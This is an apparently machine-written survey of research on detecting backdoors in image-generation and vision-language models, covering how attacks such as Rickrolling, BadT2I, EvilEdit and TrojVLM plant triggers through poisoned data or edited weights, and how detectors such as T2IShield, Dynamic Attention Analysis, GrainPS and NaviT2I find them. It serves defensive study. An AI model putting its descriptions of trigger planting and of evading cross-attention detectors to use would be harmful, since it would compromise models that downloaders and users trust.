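# Detecting backdoors in diffusion and vision-language models through their internal representations

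## Backdoors and the parts of a model where they can be seen

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs, the model is supposed to work as it did before. Image-generation models are exposed to backdoors because most people who run them download the weights from public sites such as Hugging Face and cannot easily tell whether someone has changed them.

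In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) give an example of two kinds of damage. They altered the component that reads the prompt in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open text-to-image model, so that one odd character in a prompt turns the picture black and white. When they then asked the altered model for "a black and white photo of a cat", without the odd character, the cat came out in colour. The first kind of damage is the backdoor itself, in which a trigger in the prompt produces the attacker's chosen output, called the target. The second is trigger-free semantic corruption, in which planting the backdoor harms the model's handling of ordinary (benign) prompts. Researchers have built many tools that look for the first kind inside the model, and what those tools can detect depends on how the model is put together.

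### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion's three main modules are a text encoder, an image autoencoder and a denoiser (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*). A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a beginning marker and an end marker. The text encoder turns each token into a vector that depends on that token and the ones before it, so a trigger early in the prompt can change the vectors of every word after it. The end marker comes after all the words, and researchers generally take its vector to summarise the whole prompt (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

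The picture starts as random noise in a compressed space. At each step the denoiser receives the noisy picture, the step number and the prompt vectors, and predicts the noise. The program removes some of that noise before the next step. Detection experiments commonly use 50 steps. The denoiser makes each prediction twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the text more closely. At the end the autoencoder's decoder expands the result into pixels.

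The text reaches the picture through cross-attention layers in the denoiser. At step $t$ such a layer computes

$$M_t=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_tK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{output}_t=M_tV .$$

$Q_t$ holds the queries, one vector for each image position, which the layer computes by multiplying the denoiser's current features by a learned matrix $W_Q$. $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values, one of each per token, which the layer computes from the prompt vectors using two other learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The product $Q_tK^{\top}$, where $\top$ means transpose, has a row for every image position and a column for every token, and each score in it measures how well that query matches that key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from growing with $d$. Softmax then turns each row into positive weights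 that add up to one. The resulting matrix, $M_t$, contains the weights the layer uses to mix the tokens' values at each image position.

A token's cross-attention map is its column of $M_t$, reshaped to match the image. For "a cat on a sofa", the map for "cat" is usually bright where the cat is forming. A prompt of $L$ tokens gives $L$ maps at every step. Since each row of $M_t$ sums to one, any weight that goes to a trigger must come from the other tokens, which is a reason to expect traces of the trigger in their maps too.

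Zhai and colleagues showed the trigger's attention maps for three of their own backdoors. When the target was a small patch in the corner of the image, the trigger's attention fell on the patch. When the target was to turn dogs into cats, it fell on the nose, whiskers and ears, the features that make a cat look different from a dog. When the target was a black-and-white style, it spread over the whole picture. The maps do show a trace of the backdoor, but its shape depends on the target, and a style leaves no particular spot to look at.

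### From a picture to text

Generative vision-language models such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL take in an image and a question and write text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, describes the usual design. An image encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors. An adapter, which may be a single linear layer or a small network, converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, based on the image, the question and what it has already written. In LLaVA, the image vectors and the words are in one sequence, so the language model's ordinary attention links them, and an inspector can see how much weight each part of the image receives.

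Contrastive encoders turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, rather than generating images or text. CLIP, the best-known, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on pictures and their captions. Training moves the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. This produces a shared space in which the angle between two embeddings measures how close their inputs are in meaning. An attacker who backdoors such a model typically moves the embeddings of images containing the trigger towards those of a target class.

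CLIP matters here mainly because other systems reuse its parts. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use its text encoder, LLaVA uses its image encoder, and researchers use a clean copy of CLIP to judge whether a generated picture fits its prompt. A backdoor in a reused part carries over to the new system. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) put 32 backdoors into a text encoder meant for Stable Diffusion, then used the same encoder, unmodified, in an image search engine. Queries containing a trigger returned pictures close to the attacker's targets.

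### Which part each attack alters

A handful of attacks turn up again and again in tests of defences. Five of them are aimed at text-to-image models:

- Rickrolling changes only the text encoder. Struppek and colleagues tie a single character, for instance a Cyrillic letter that looks Latin, to a whole substitute prompt or to one added attribute such as a black-and-white style.
- VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder untouched. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, use words in the caption as the trigger, and the backdoor sits in LoRA weights, a small low-rank add-on to the model.
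- BadT2I works through training data: Zhai and colleagues fine-tune the model on manipulated image-text pairs, which puts the backdoor in the denoising process.
- EvilEdit needs no training data. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, rewrite the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, 2.2% of the parameters, so that the trigger phrase yields the keys and values of the target.
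- IBA alters the text encoder and uses a sentence structure as its trigger, so that no single word is suspicious.

For vision-language models the usual three are these:

- BadNets began in 2017 as an attack on image classifiers, with a fixed patch as the trigger. The *BackdoorVLM* benchmark adapts it in text, image and combined versions and plants it through poisoned fine-tuning data.
- TrojVLM changes only the adapter. Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *TrojVLM*, make a small pixel pattern insert a chosen word or sentence into an otherwise accurate caption.
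- VLOOD also sits in the adapter, but *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) shows that the attacker can manage with data unlike the model's own.

How early a trace can appear in the computation depends on which part of the model the attack alters. Rickrolling changes the prompt embeddings, so its effects are present before denoising starts. EvilEdit and VillanDiffusion leave the text encoder unchanged, so a defender who compares only prompt embeddings with those of a clean copy will find no difference. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) measures how far each token of a prompt shifts the activations inside the model during generation. In Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit, the trigger token shifted them differently from the other tokens in the early steps, though the difference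 was clearer for the first two attacks than for BadT2I and EvilEdit. A defender also cannot safely skip any part of a vision-language model, because the *BackdoorVLM* experiments planted backdoors by fine-tuning almost any of the major components.

### What carried over from classifiers, and what did not

Looking for backdoors in activations began with work on image classifiers. Suppose an attacker has taught a classifier to label any picture with a yellow square as "cat". The classifier now gives a real cat and a dog with a yellow square the same label, but it responds to fur and ears in the first picture and to the square in the second. In the later layers, the activations for these two kinds of picture therefore tend to form separate groups, which researchers call latent separability. Experiments show this tendency, but it is not guaranteed for every attack.

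Two methods from 2018 look for poisoned training images in a model's activations. One of them, activation clustering, by Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM, takes all training images with a given label, records their activations in the last hidden layer, compresses these to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. Poisoned images tend to form a small, distinct cluster, whereas a clean class splits arbitrarily into two clusters of similar size.

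Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, replaces the clustering with a score. Write $h_i$ for the activation vector of image $i$ and $\bar h$ for the average over its class. Subtract the average from every vector, find the direction $v$ (of length one) along which the remainders vary most, and compute

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

If the poisoned images are a minority and lie far enough from the rest, much of the variation is along the line between the two groups, so $v$ points roughly along that line and the poisoned images get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the model.

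Both methods rely on the class label, which groups examples that ought to resemble one another. A generative model has no such label. Its prompts cover thousands of subjects, so a small, tight cluster in its activations may be poisoned examples or harmless prompts about one subject, such as lighthouses. The output is also less useful for detection. A backdoored classifier gives a wrong label, whereas TrojVLM's caption is correct apart from the inserted words, and a BadT2I image can match the prompt except for one animal replaced by another.

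Another standard way to detect backdoors in classifiers is to alter the input and check whether the label changes, because a trigger tends to keep it fixed. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* gives two reasons why this works poorly for text-to-image models. Changing a harmless word changes the picture even when a trigger is present, since the backdoor controls only part of the image, and every trial requires generating a full image. Struppek and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that most published defences were for image classification. They expected detection from activations to be promising but left it to others.

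Work on text classifiers found a sign of backdoors that can be detected without image labels. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) inserted a trigger word such as "completely" into film reviews and examined the attention heads of backdoored language models. In some heads, attention that normally went to a sentiment word like "brilliant" moved to the trigger. Pruning those heads improved accuracy on the triggered reviews, which suggests that the shift was part of how the backdoor worked. The dissertation also describes an attack that deliberately concentrates attention on the trigger in chosen heads, yet average attention statistics did not reveal it. Detection methods that assume a fixed attention pattern may therefore miss some backdoors.

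### Four jobs for a defender

"Defence" covers four jobs that need different kinds of access.

| Task | What the defender has to settle | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Which examples to discard before training or retraining | The training set, and a model to compute activations on it |
| Screening inputs (input-level detection) | Whether this prompt or image contains a trigger | The running model, with its attention maps or activations; usually sample inputs to set a threshold |
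| Auditing a model (model-level detection) | Whether the suspect model holds a backdoor at all | The weights, but not the trigger; for some methods a clean reference model |
| Removing a backdoor | How to change the weights so that the trigger stops working | The right to edit the weights, plus the trigger, clean data or a clean reference model |

Someone who downloads a finished model seldom has its training data, so filtering is mostly a job for whoever trains or fine-tunes the model. A downloader can use the other three. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes such a defender, who does not know whether the model has a backdoor but can read and patch its parameters. A customer of a closed image service sees only the pictures and cannot inspect the model's internals.

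The clean reference model is the hardest requirement in the table to meet. One may well exist for a tampered copy of Stable Diffusion, because the original release is public. But if someone has fine-tuned a model for months, its differences from the original will include legitimate changes as well as any malicious ones, and the defender has to tell them apart.

### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. It is easy to count for text. Lyu and colleagues, for example, report 0.999 if 999 of 1,000 captions contain the planted phrase. Images require a judgment about what counts as a success. Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to make that judgment, and the highest success rates they found were 98.8% for a planted patch, 73% for a swapped object and 75.7% for a style. Struppek and colleagues thought success rate was a poor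 fit for image generators and mostly measured how close the triggered prompts came to the target in embedding space.

These rates affect how to interpret a detection test. If a style backdoor works three times in four, a quarter of the triggered prompts produce normal pictures, and a detector that looks for the trigger's effects may find little in them. Some backdoors hardly work. In the *BackdoorVLM* tests, with about 1% of the training data poisoned, the text version of BadNets made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer every time, and the image version never did.

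The benchmark also records the rate without the trigger, which matters most when the target is something the model does even without a backdoor. In the jailbreak test, for example, the clean LLaVA-1.5 already complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests.

For the detectors themselves the two common measures are F1 and AUROC. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that really contain a trigger, with recall, the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags:

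$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

If a detector flags 90 of 100 triggered prompts and 10 of 100 benign ones, its precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. With 10,000 benign prompts and the same 100 triggered ones, the same error rates produce 1,000 false alarms, and precision drops to about 8% and F1 to about 15%. An F1 score therefore means little without the mix of inputs and the threshold used. Flagging every prompt in an evenly split test gives an F1 of about 67%, so 50% should not be treated as the baseline for guessing.

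AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen triggered input a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold. Chance is 50% and perfect ranking is 100%, whatever the proportion of triggered inputs. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a detector with a high AUROC can still flag too many benign inputs if its user has no good way to choose a threshold.

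## Detecting triggers from cross-attention maps

Words for different objects normally have different cross-attention maps. While building T2IShield in 2024, Wang and colleagues noticed that in prompts with a Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion trigger, the maps of the other words come to resemble the trigger's. They named this effect, in which the trigger suppresses the other tokens, assimilation. They reasoned that these backdoors produce the same target whatever else is in the prompt, which requires the other words to have no effect on the output.

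A defender can measure assimilation without knowing the trigger. If a prompt's cross-attention maps are unusually similar to one another, the prompt probably contains a trigger. T2IShield includes two input-level detectors based on this idea. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier method for detecting triggered prompts in text-to-image models.

### Measuring how alike the maps are

Both detectors let the model generate the image in 50 steps and average each token's map over all of them. That leaves one map $M^{(i)}$ for each of the $L$ tokens. The simpler detector, which Wang and colleagues call F Norm Threshold Truncation and which "distance detector" describes well enough, takes the mean $\bar M$ of these maps and computes how far the maps lie from it on average:

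$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F ,\qquad \lVert A\rVert_F=\sqrt{\sum_{x,y}A_{xy}^2}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is the ordinary length of a grid of numbers: square every cell, add the squares and take the root.

Take three tokens with 2-by-2 maps, each lighting a different cell:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar M=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&1/3\\1/3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

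Every map differs from the mean by 2/3 in its own cell and by 1/3 in two others, so its distance is $\sqrt{4/9+1/9+1/9}\approx 0.82$, and $F$ is also 0.82. If the three maps were identical, each would equal the mean and $F$ would be 0. A low score therefore points to assimilation. Real maps have many more cells and higher scores. Wang and colleagues flag a prompt when $F$ falls below 2.5.

They set that threshold by scoring 3,000 benign and 3,000 triggered prompts. The triggered scores had two peaks, with Rickrolling's well below the benign scores and VillanDiffusion's closer to them, overlapping considerably. A Rickrolling trigger makes the other maps match in both shape and brightness. Under VillanDiffusion the shapes converge but the brightness still varies from token to token, so the maps differ more.

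A single average also discards information. Two prompts can have the same $F$ even though the maps of one differ along a single pattern and the maps of the other differ in many unrelated ways. The covariance detector (Covariance Discriminant Analysis) keeps more of this structure. It flattens each map into a list of numbers, compresses the list to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis, and computes the covariance of the resulting vectors $s_i$:

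$$C_{ab}=\frac{\sum_{i}(s_{ia}-\bar s_a)(s_{ib}-\bar s_b)}{L-1}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ index the 20 dimensions, $s_{ia}$ is entry $a$ of the vector $s_i$, and $\bar s_a$ is the average of that entry over the tokens. The diagonal entries of $C$ show how much each dimension varies across tokens, and the other entries show which dimensions vary together. $C$ is 20 by 20 for every prompt, so prompts of different lengths can be compared.

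The detector next takes the matrix logarithm of the covariance matrix. It splits the matrix into directions and amounts of variation, $C=U\Sigma U^{\top}$, and replaces each amount with its logarithm, giving $\log C=U(\log\Sigma)U^{\top}$. This step is needed because a linear classifier works poorly on covariance matrices, which do not fill a flat space (subtracting one from another may not give a covariance matrix). Their logarithms do lie in a flat space, and a drop in variation from 1 to 0.1 now counts as much as a drop from 0.1 to 0.01.

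Finally, linear discriminant analysis finds the line along which benign and triggered examples are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. The detector classifies a new prompt as benign or triggered by its position on that line.

### What the labels cost

Wang and colleagues planted eight backdoors with each of the two attacks in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained on 3,000 benign and 3,000 triggered prompts covering eight of the sixteen triggers, then tested on another 3,000 of each with the other eight triggers, which also had different targets. The covariance detector reached an average F1 of 88.9% and the distance detector 86.5%. The distance detector scored higher on Rickrolling, at 95.0% against 90.8%, but lower on VillanDiffusion, at 78.0% against 86.9%. About a third of the prompts it flagged on VillanDiffusion were benign, in a test where half the prompts had triggers.

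The covariance detector needs labeled triggered prompts for training, and a defender who does not know the trigger has none. The defender has to plant backdoors in other models using public attacks, collect triggered prompts from those models, and hope that the unknown backdoor behaves similarly. The backdoors in the main test did, because both attacks appeared in training. Wang and colleagues also trained the detector on one attack and tested it on the other. After training on VillanDiffusion alone, its F1 on Rickrolling fell from 90.8% to 79.7%, and it missed about a third of the triggered prompts. After training on Rickrolling alone, its F1 on VillanDiffusion fell from 86.9% to 79.0%.

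The distance detector lost half a point or less in the same exchange. It has less to overfit because it takes only one number, the threshold, from the labelled samples. The threshold still depends on those samples, though, and the experiment could not show whether 2.5 suits a third kind of attack.

The distance detector's computation takes only 9.4 milliseconds and the covariance detector's takes 11.7. But both detectors have to wait for all 50 denoising steps, so they can flag a trigger only after the image has been generated.

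T2IShield also tries to find the trigger in a flagged prompt so that the user can edit it out of the model. It splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from one half and compares it with the original picture. If the two look alike, it continues searching in that half; otherwise, it tries the other. The search ends at a single token or, if neither half reproduces the picture, treats the detection as a false alarm. Using CLIP to measure similarity, the search reached an F1 of 86.4% and took about 39 seconds per prompt. It works only if the trigger still produces the target after half of the other words are removed.

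### Backdoors that leave the rest of the prompt alone

That condition, like assimilation itself, fits a backdoor that replaces the whole picture. A backdoor that turns a cat into a zebra doesn't have to suppress "sofa" or "by the window", and one that adds a painter's style can leave every object in place. The other words still affect the image as usual, so their maps should stay distinct.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) developed this objection in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* by comparing the maps directly. Under Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, the maps of a triggered prompt were nearly uniform, as T2IShield requires. Under EvilEdit, they looked much like those of a clean prompt, except that the map for the trigger phrase "beautiful cat" highlighted the zebra in the generated image. The rest of the prompt, "walking among people", still shaped the scene. They found the same with a backdoor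 planted through personalisation, which teaches a model a new object from a few photographs. They call these backdoors class-specific, and those that override the whole prompt universal.

Neuron activations show the same pattern. In the experiments in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation*, masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt barely changed the model's internal state under Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, because the trigger largely determined that state. Under BadT2I and EvilEdit, the ordinary words still affected the state, so masking one changed it.

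This limitation of T2IShield is clearest when the attack stays the same and only the target changes. Rickrolling plants a backdoor in the text encoder and has two versions. In one, the trigger substitutes a whole prompt, and in the other it changes a single attribute, in this case style. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reports that the T2IShield detectors scored an F1 of 95% to 98% on the whole-prompt version and 14% to 16% on the attribute version. The latter is slightly better than the roughly 4% that flagging every prompt would have scored, since only 60 of the 3,000 prompts contained a trigger.

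### How fast the end marker's attention changes

Wang and colleagues followed up T2IShield a year later with *Dynamic Attention Analysis*. T2IShield averages the maps over all the denoising steps, which discards their order. *Dynamic Attention Analysis* tracks how the maps change from one step to the next, especially the map for the end marker, which summarises the prompt.

*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that a diffusion model settles the overall shape of the picture before filling in details, and that the end marker strongly influences the shape in that early stage. Wang and colleagues expected attention in a benign prompt to start on the end marker and then move quickly to the words that matter. In a triggered prompt, they suggest, the model is reproducing a memorised pattern, and attention spreads to the other words more slowly.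 They compared 1,500 benign and 1,500 triggered prompts under Rickrolling and found that, as expected, the end marker's map changed more slowly when a trigger was present.

To express it, write $M_i^t$ for the map of token $i$ at step $t$, with the end marker as token $L$. The change over one step is $\Delta M_i^t=M_i^{t+1}-M_i^t$. Call the average change of the other tokens $A^t$. The relative evolve rate is then

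$$\mathrm{RER}_L^t=\Delta M_L^t-A^t .$$

All the maps change faster at some steps than at others. Subtracting the average removes this shared variation and shows whether the end marker's map changes faster or slower than those of the other tokens.

The relative evolve rate is still a whole grid of numbers, and a detector needs one. The independent version of Dynamic Attention Analysis measures each token's change by its Frobenius norm before comparing, and adds up the results over a few early steps:

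$$S=\sum_{j=t}^{t+s}\left(\lVert\Delta M_L^j\rVert_F-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\lVert\Delta M_i^j\rVert_F\right).$$

Wang and colleagues use three steps, starting at step 3. Suppose the end marker's map changes by 0.004 at each step and the other maps change by 0.003 on average. The score is then 0.003, which is above their threshold of 0.00048, so the prompt passes. If the two rates were swapped, the score would be −0.003 and the detector would flag the prompt. In their data, most benign prompts scored above zero and most triggered prompts scored below it.

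This treats every map separately, although the tokens compete for the same attention. The graph-based version links them. At each step it makes every token a node in a network and gives each pair of tokens a weight $W_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which is highest for the pair whose maps are most alike. Each node also has a state $x_i$, a single number that evolves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\gamma_i x_i+c\sum_{j\neq i}W_{ij}\,(x_j-x_i).$$

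The first term makes each token's state decay at its own rate, since $\gamma_i$ is negative. The second pulls the state towards those of tokens with similar maps, and $c$ sets the strength of this pull. Wang and colleagues use $c=1$, with $\gamma_i=-10$ for the end marker and $-1$ for every other token. They solve the equation numerically and then proceed as before, using the change in $x_i$ instead of the change in the map, over six steps from step 1. They also prove that the states always settle, though this has no bearing on whether triggered prompts stand out.

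They used each of five attacks to train six backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, four for choosing the steps and thresholds and two for testing. They made each benign prompt by removing the trigger from a triggered one, so the two groups had the same subject matter. They also dropped triggered prompts that failed to produce the target, so the scores apply only to cases where the backdoor worked. The table gives AUROC, with F1 in brackets, both as percentages.

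| Attack | T2IShield, distance detector | Dynamic Attention Analysis, independent | Dynamic Attention Analysis, graph-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 100.0 (96.9) | 98.1 (95.7) | 99.8 (99.0) |
| VillanDiffusion | 88.9 (80.0) | 99.2 (95.2) | 99.5 (96.5) |
| EvilEdit | 57.1 (7.8) | 78.1 (75.3) | 80.2 (74.8) |
| IBA | 94.1 (0.7) | 95.1 (56.7) | 97.5 (66.7) |
| BadT2I | 59.9 (22.2) | 60.4 (50.0) | 61.3 (60.5) |
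| Average | 79.99 (41.52) | 86.17 (74.57) | 87.67 (79.49) |

The graph-based version almost doubles the average F1 of the best earlier method, from 41.52% to 79.49%, but its AUROC rises by less than eight points. Much of the F1 gap comes from the choice of thresholds. On IBA, T2IShield's distance detector has an F1 of under 1% but an AUROC of 94%. It ranks most triggered prompts as more suspicious than benign ones, but nearly all of them score above its threshold of 2.5, so it doesn't flag them. AUROC is the fairer comparison here because Dynamic Attention Analysis used thresholds fitted to samples of these same five attacks, while T2IShield used its old threshold.

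By that measure, the real gains are on VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit. On EvilEdit, the class-specific case that prompted the objection, the end marker carries a signal that the averaged maps had lost. On BadT2I, the detector scores 61%, only a little better than chance, and its F1 is below the 67% that flagging every prompt would get. When Wang and colleagues replaced the Frobenius distance in the graph with a measure of structural similarity, the BadT2I figure rose to 71%, but the IBA figure fell from 98% to 83%.

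Of the token choices tested, the end marker worked best. Using the beginning marker or all tokens together instead lowered the average AUROC of both versions to between 64% and 68%. The choice of steps matters mainly for the graph-based version. The independent version kept an F1 of around 80% on the training samples for nearly every window tested. The graph-based version was just as steady for windows starting at step 0 or 1, but its F1 fell to almost zero for windows that started at step 3 and ran for more than a few steps. Anyone using the graph-based version on a different model would want to check this setting first.

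Stopping early makes the method fast. On one graphics card, the independent version took 0.32 seconds per prompt and the graph-based version took 0.41, compared with about 3.2 for T2IShield. The method can also block a prompt before the image is generated. Longer prompts were easier, and both versions came close to 100% on Rickrolling when prompts had more than 60 tokens. Wang and colleagues guess that a trigger needs a stronger effect to override more words.

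They also tried a variant of EvilEdit designed with this detector in mind. The graph-based version's AUROC fell from 86% to 83%, while the attack's success rate fell further, from 80% to 56%. Detection has been worse on newer attacks on single objects. In *Awakening the Hydra*, a different team, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), ran the detectors at their default settings on such an attack. Dynamic Attention Analysis had an F1 of 20% to 66%, depending on the version and the dataset, and T2IShield had 8% to 32%.

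### Comparing an object word with its own meaning

Xu and colleagues reasoned that, because a backdoor may affect only one object in the picture, a detector should examine the object words one at a time. Their method, GrainPS, uses the keys and values, which depend only on the prompt, instead of the attention maps.

In a clean model, the keys and values for "beautiful cat" are close to those for "cat", because an adjective changes a noun's meaning only a little. The two sets are far apart once EvilEdit has made "beautiful cat" a trigger for zebras. Xu and colleagues call this semantic misalignment and also found it in models with universal backdoors.

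GrainPS begins by tagging the parts of speech in a prompt and picking out the object words. It then pairs every word with every object word, so a twelve-word prompt with three objects gives 36 pairs. For a pair made of word $w$ and object $o$, it computes a semantics alignment score:

$$\mathrm{SA}(w,o)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\cos\!\big(W_l\,c_{wo},\,W_l\,c_o\big)-\cos\!\big(f_{wo},\,f_o\big).$$

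Here $c_{wo}$ and $c_o$ are the text encoder's embeddings of the pair and of the object word alone, and $W_l$ stands for the key and value matrices of cross-attention layer $l$. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge, so its average over the $n$ layers measures how far the word $w$ shifts the object from its usual meaning in the suspect model.

The second term corrects for words that should have this effect. A motorcycle store differs a lot from a store in general, so a detector without the correction would take "motorcycle" for a trigger. GrainPS therefore also measures how similar the two phrases are using embeddings $f_{wo}$ and $f_o$ from BERT, a separate language model that the attacker has not tampered with. For example, if the cross-attention similarity is 0.5 for both "motorcycle store" and "beautiful cat", but the BERT similarity is 0.6 for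 the store and 0.9 for the cat, the scores are −0.1 and −0.4. The cat's lower score indicates that "beautiful" changes the cross-attention map much more than its meaning explains.

To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 clean prompts through a pre-trained diffusion model and averaged the lowest 5% of the scores, which gave about −0.29. A pair that scores below the threshold adds one mark against the word, or two if the word is next to the object. GrainPS flags the prompt when a word collects enough marks, and names that word as the likely trigger. Calibration requires no triggered prompts, which avoids the labelling problem that T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis share. The threshold also barely depends on the number of prompts, staying between −0.275 and −0.291 for 10 to 10,000 prompts.

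GrainPS achieved an average F1 of 91.29%, against 54.44% for T2IShield, in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four attacks. The tests used six backdoored models per attack, with 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts per model. GrainPS had a moderate lead on the two universal attacks, Rickrolling (96.7% against 87.7%) and VillanDiffusion (93.1% against 73.7%). Its lead was much larger on the two class-specific attacks, EvilEdit (86.9% against 36.0%) and the personalisation backdoor (88.4% against 20.4%).

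The results for finding the trigger word show the same split. T2IShield's halving search did well on VillanDiffusion, with an F1 of 91%, but never found the trigger under EvilEdit, where GrainPS scored 83.6%. When Xu and colleagues let a single low-scoring pair flag a word, GrainPS's score on EvilEdit dropped to 73.7%, because ordinary phrases sometimes fall below the threshold too. Removing BERT lowered it less, to 79.4%. In their timing, GrainPS was also slightly faster than T2IShield, at 11.8 seconds against 13.1.

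### The trigger each method expects

T2IShield detects triggers that overwhelm the rest of the prompt. Dynamic Attention Analysis only needs the trigger to delay the end marker's attention in the first few steps, so it catches some backdoors that T2IShield misses. BadT2I shows that a backdoor can work with hardly any such delay.

GrainPS can detect a trigger only if it is a word that shifts the keys and values of an object word when the two appear together with no other words. This requirement is weaker in one way, since the rest of the image can stay the same, but it excludes other attacks. IBA's trigger is a sentence structure, which is lost when the sentence is split into pairs of words. A backdoor that changes only the style may not affect the meaning of an object word such as "cat". If the backdoor is in other layers of the denoiser, as it may be with BadT2I, the keys and values could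 look normal. Xu and colleagues tested none of these cases, so GrainPS might do better on them than this reasoning suggests, but its 91% average is not evidence that it would.

All three methods depend on earlier observations of how triggers affect cross-attention. Attackers can use the same published findings, and some have since designed backdoors that leave weaker traces in cross-attention, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to tying a detector to any one abnormal pattern and propose modeling how benign prompts behave instead.

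## Detecting triggers by departure from benign behaviour

A detector based on one known symptom works only if the attacker's trigger produces that symptom. For example, Wang and colleagues' T2IShield detects the assimilation of attention maps, so it misses triggers that don't change the other words' maps. The alternative is to measure how the suspect model processes benign prompts internally and flag any prompt it processes differently. Statisticians call this one-class modelling, because the detector learns from examples of a single class. It suits someone who has downloaded a model, because public caption collections supply plenty of benign prompts and the method needs neither a clean reference model nor triggered prompts, which can't be collected without knowing the trigger.

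Whether this works depends on what the detector measures. BadActs, a defence for text classifiers, records the activations of individual neurons and flags inputs with unusual values. *NaviDet* (2025) tested it on backdoored copies of Stable Diffusion and reported an AUROC of 97.4% on VillanDiffusion, 81.6% on Rickrolling, 62.0% on EvilEdit and 2.0% on BadT2I. The 2.0% score means BadActs ranked almost every BadT2I prompt as more normal than the benign prompts, because the triggered prompts' activations lay closer together than those of the benign prompts. A one-class detector catches a trigger only if the trigger pushes the measurements outside the benign range, so it misses triggers that make the model's response more uniform and keep the measurements in the middle of that range.

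Three recent detectors use other measurements. NaviT2I measures how much each word changes the model's activations. SET disturbs the attention layers and records how their outputs shift. NDDL predicts each denoising step from the one before and measures the error.

### Masking one word at a time

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (ICCV 2025) presents NaviT2I, originally named NaviDet. Its first author, Shengfang Zhai, also led the work on the BadT2I attack. Zhai's team had observed that trigger tokens shift the model's activations unusually strongly in the early steps, but only on average over 500 prompts. NaviT2I uses this observation to test a single prompt.

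It replaces one token of the prompt $c$ at a time with a blank padding token, which gives a masked prompt $c_k$ for each position $k$. It skips very common words such as "a" and "of", because a backdoor tied to one of them would activate constantly. It then runs the full prompt and each masked prompt through the text encoder and only the first denoising step, always from the same starting noise.

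Next, it compares the activations. Suppose layer $l$ is a linear layer, a group that includes the attention layers, and its output $A^{(l)}$ has $N_l$ rows and $d_l$ columns. The effect of token $k$ on that layer is the average absolute change per entry:

$$\Delta_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{N_l\,d_l}\sum_{i,j}\left|A^{(l)}_{ij}(c)-A^{(l)}_{ij}(c_k)\right| .$$

For a convolutional layer, NaviT2I averages each channel over all image positions, then averages the absolute changes across channels. It sums the results for all layers to get the total effect $\Delta_k$.

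A word can have a large effect simply because it matters. Removing "elephant" from a prompt changes the picture more than removing "large". NaviT2I corrects for this by dividing by the distance between the two prompts' embeddings, where $\mathcal T$ is the text encoder:

$$V_k=\frac{\Delta_k}{\lVert\mathcal T(c)-\mathcal T(c_k)\rVert_2}.$$

A high $V_k$ means the token affects the denoiser more than its change to the embedding would explain. GrainPS makes a similar correction with BERT. NaviT2I instead uses the suspect model's own text encoder, so an attack on that encoder, such as Rickrolling, could distort the correction. NaviT2I still detected Rickrolling almost perfectly.

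The prompt's score compares its most influential token with its ordinary ones:

$$S(c)=\frac{\max_k V_k}{\text{mean of the } V_k \text{ below their 75th percentile}} .$$

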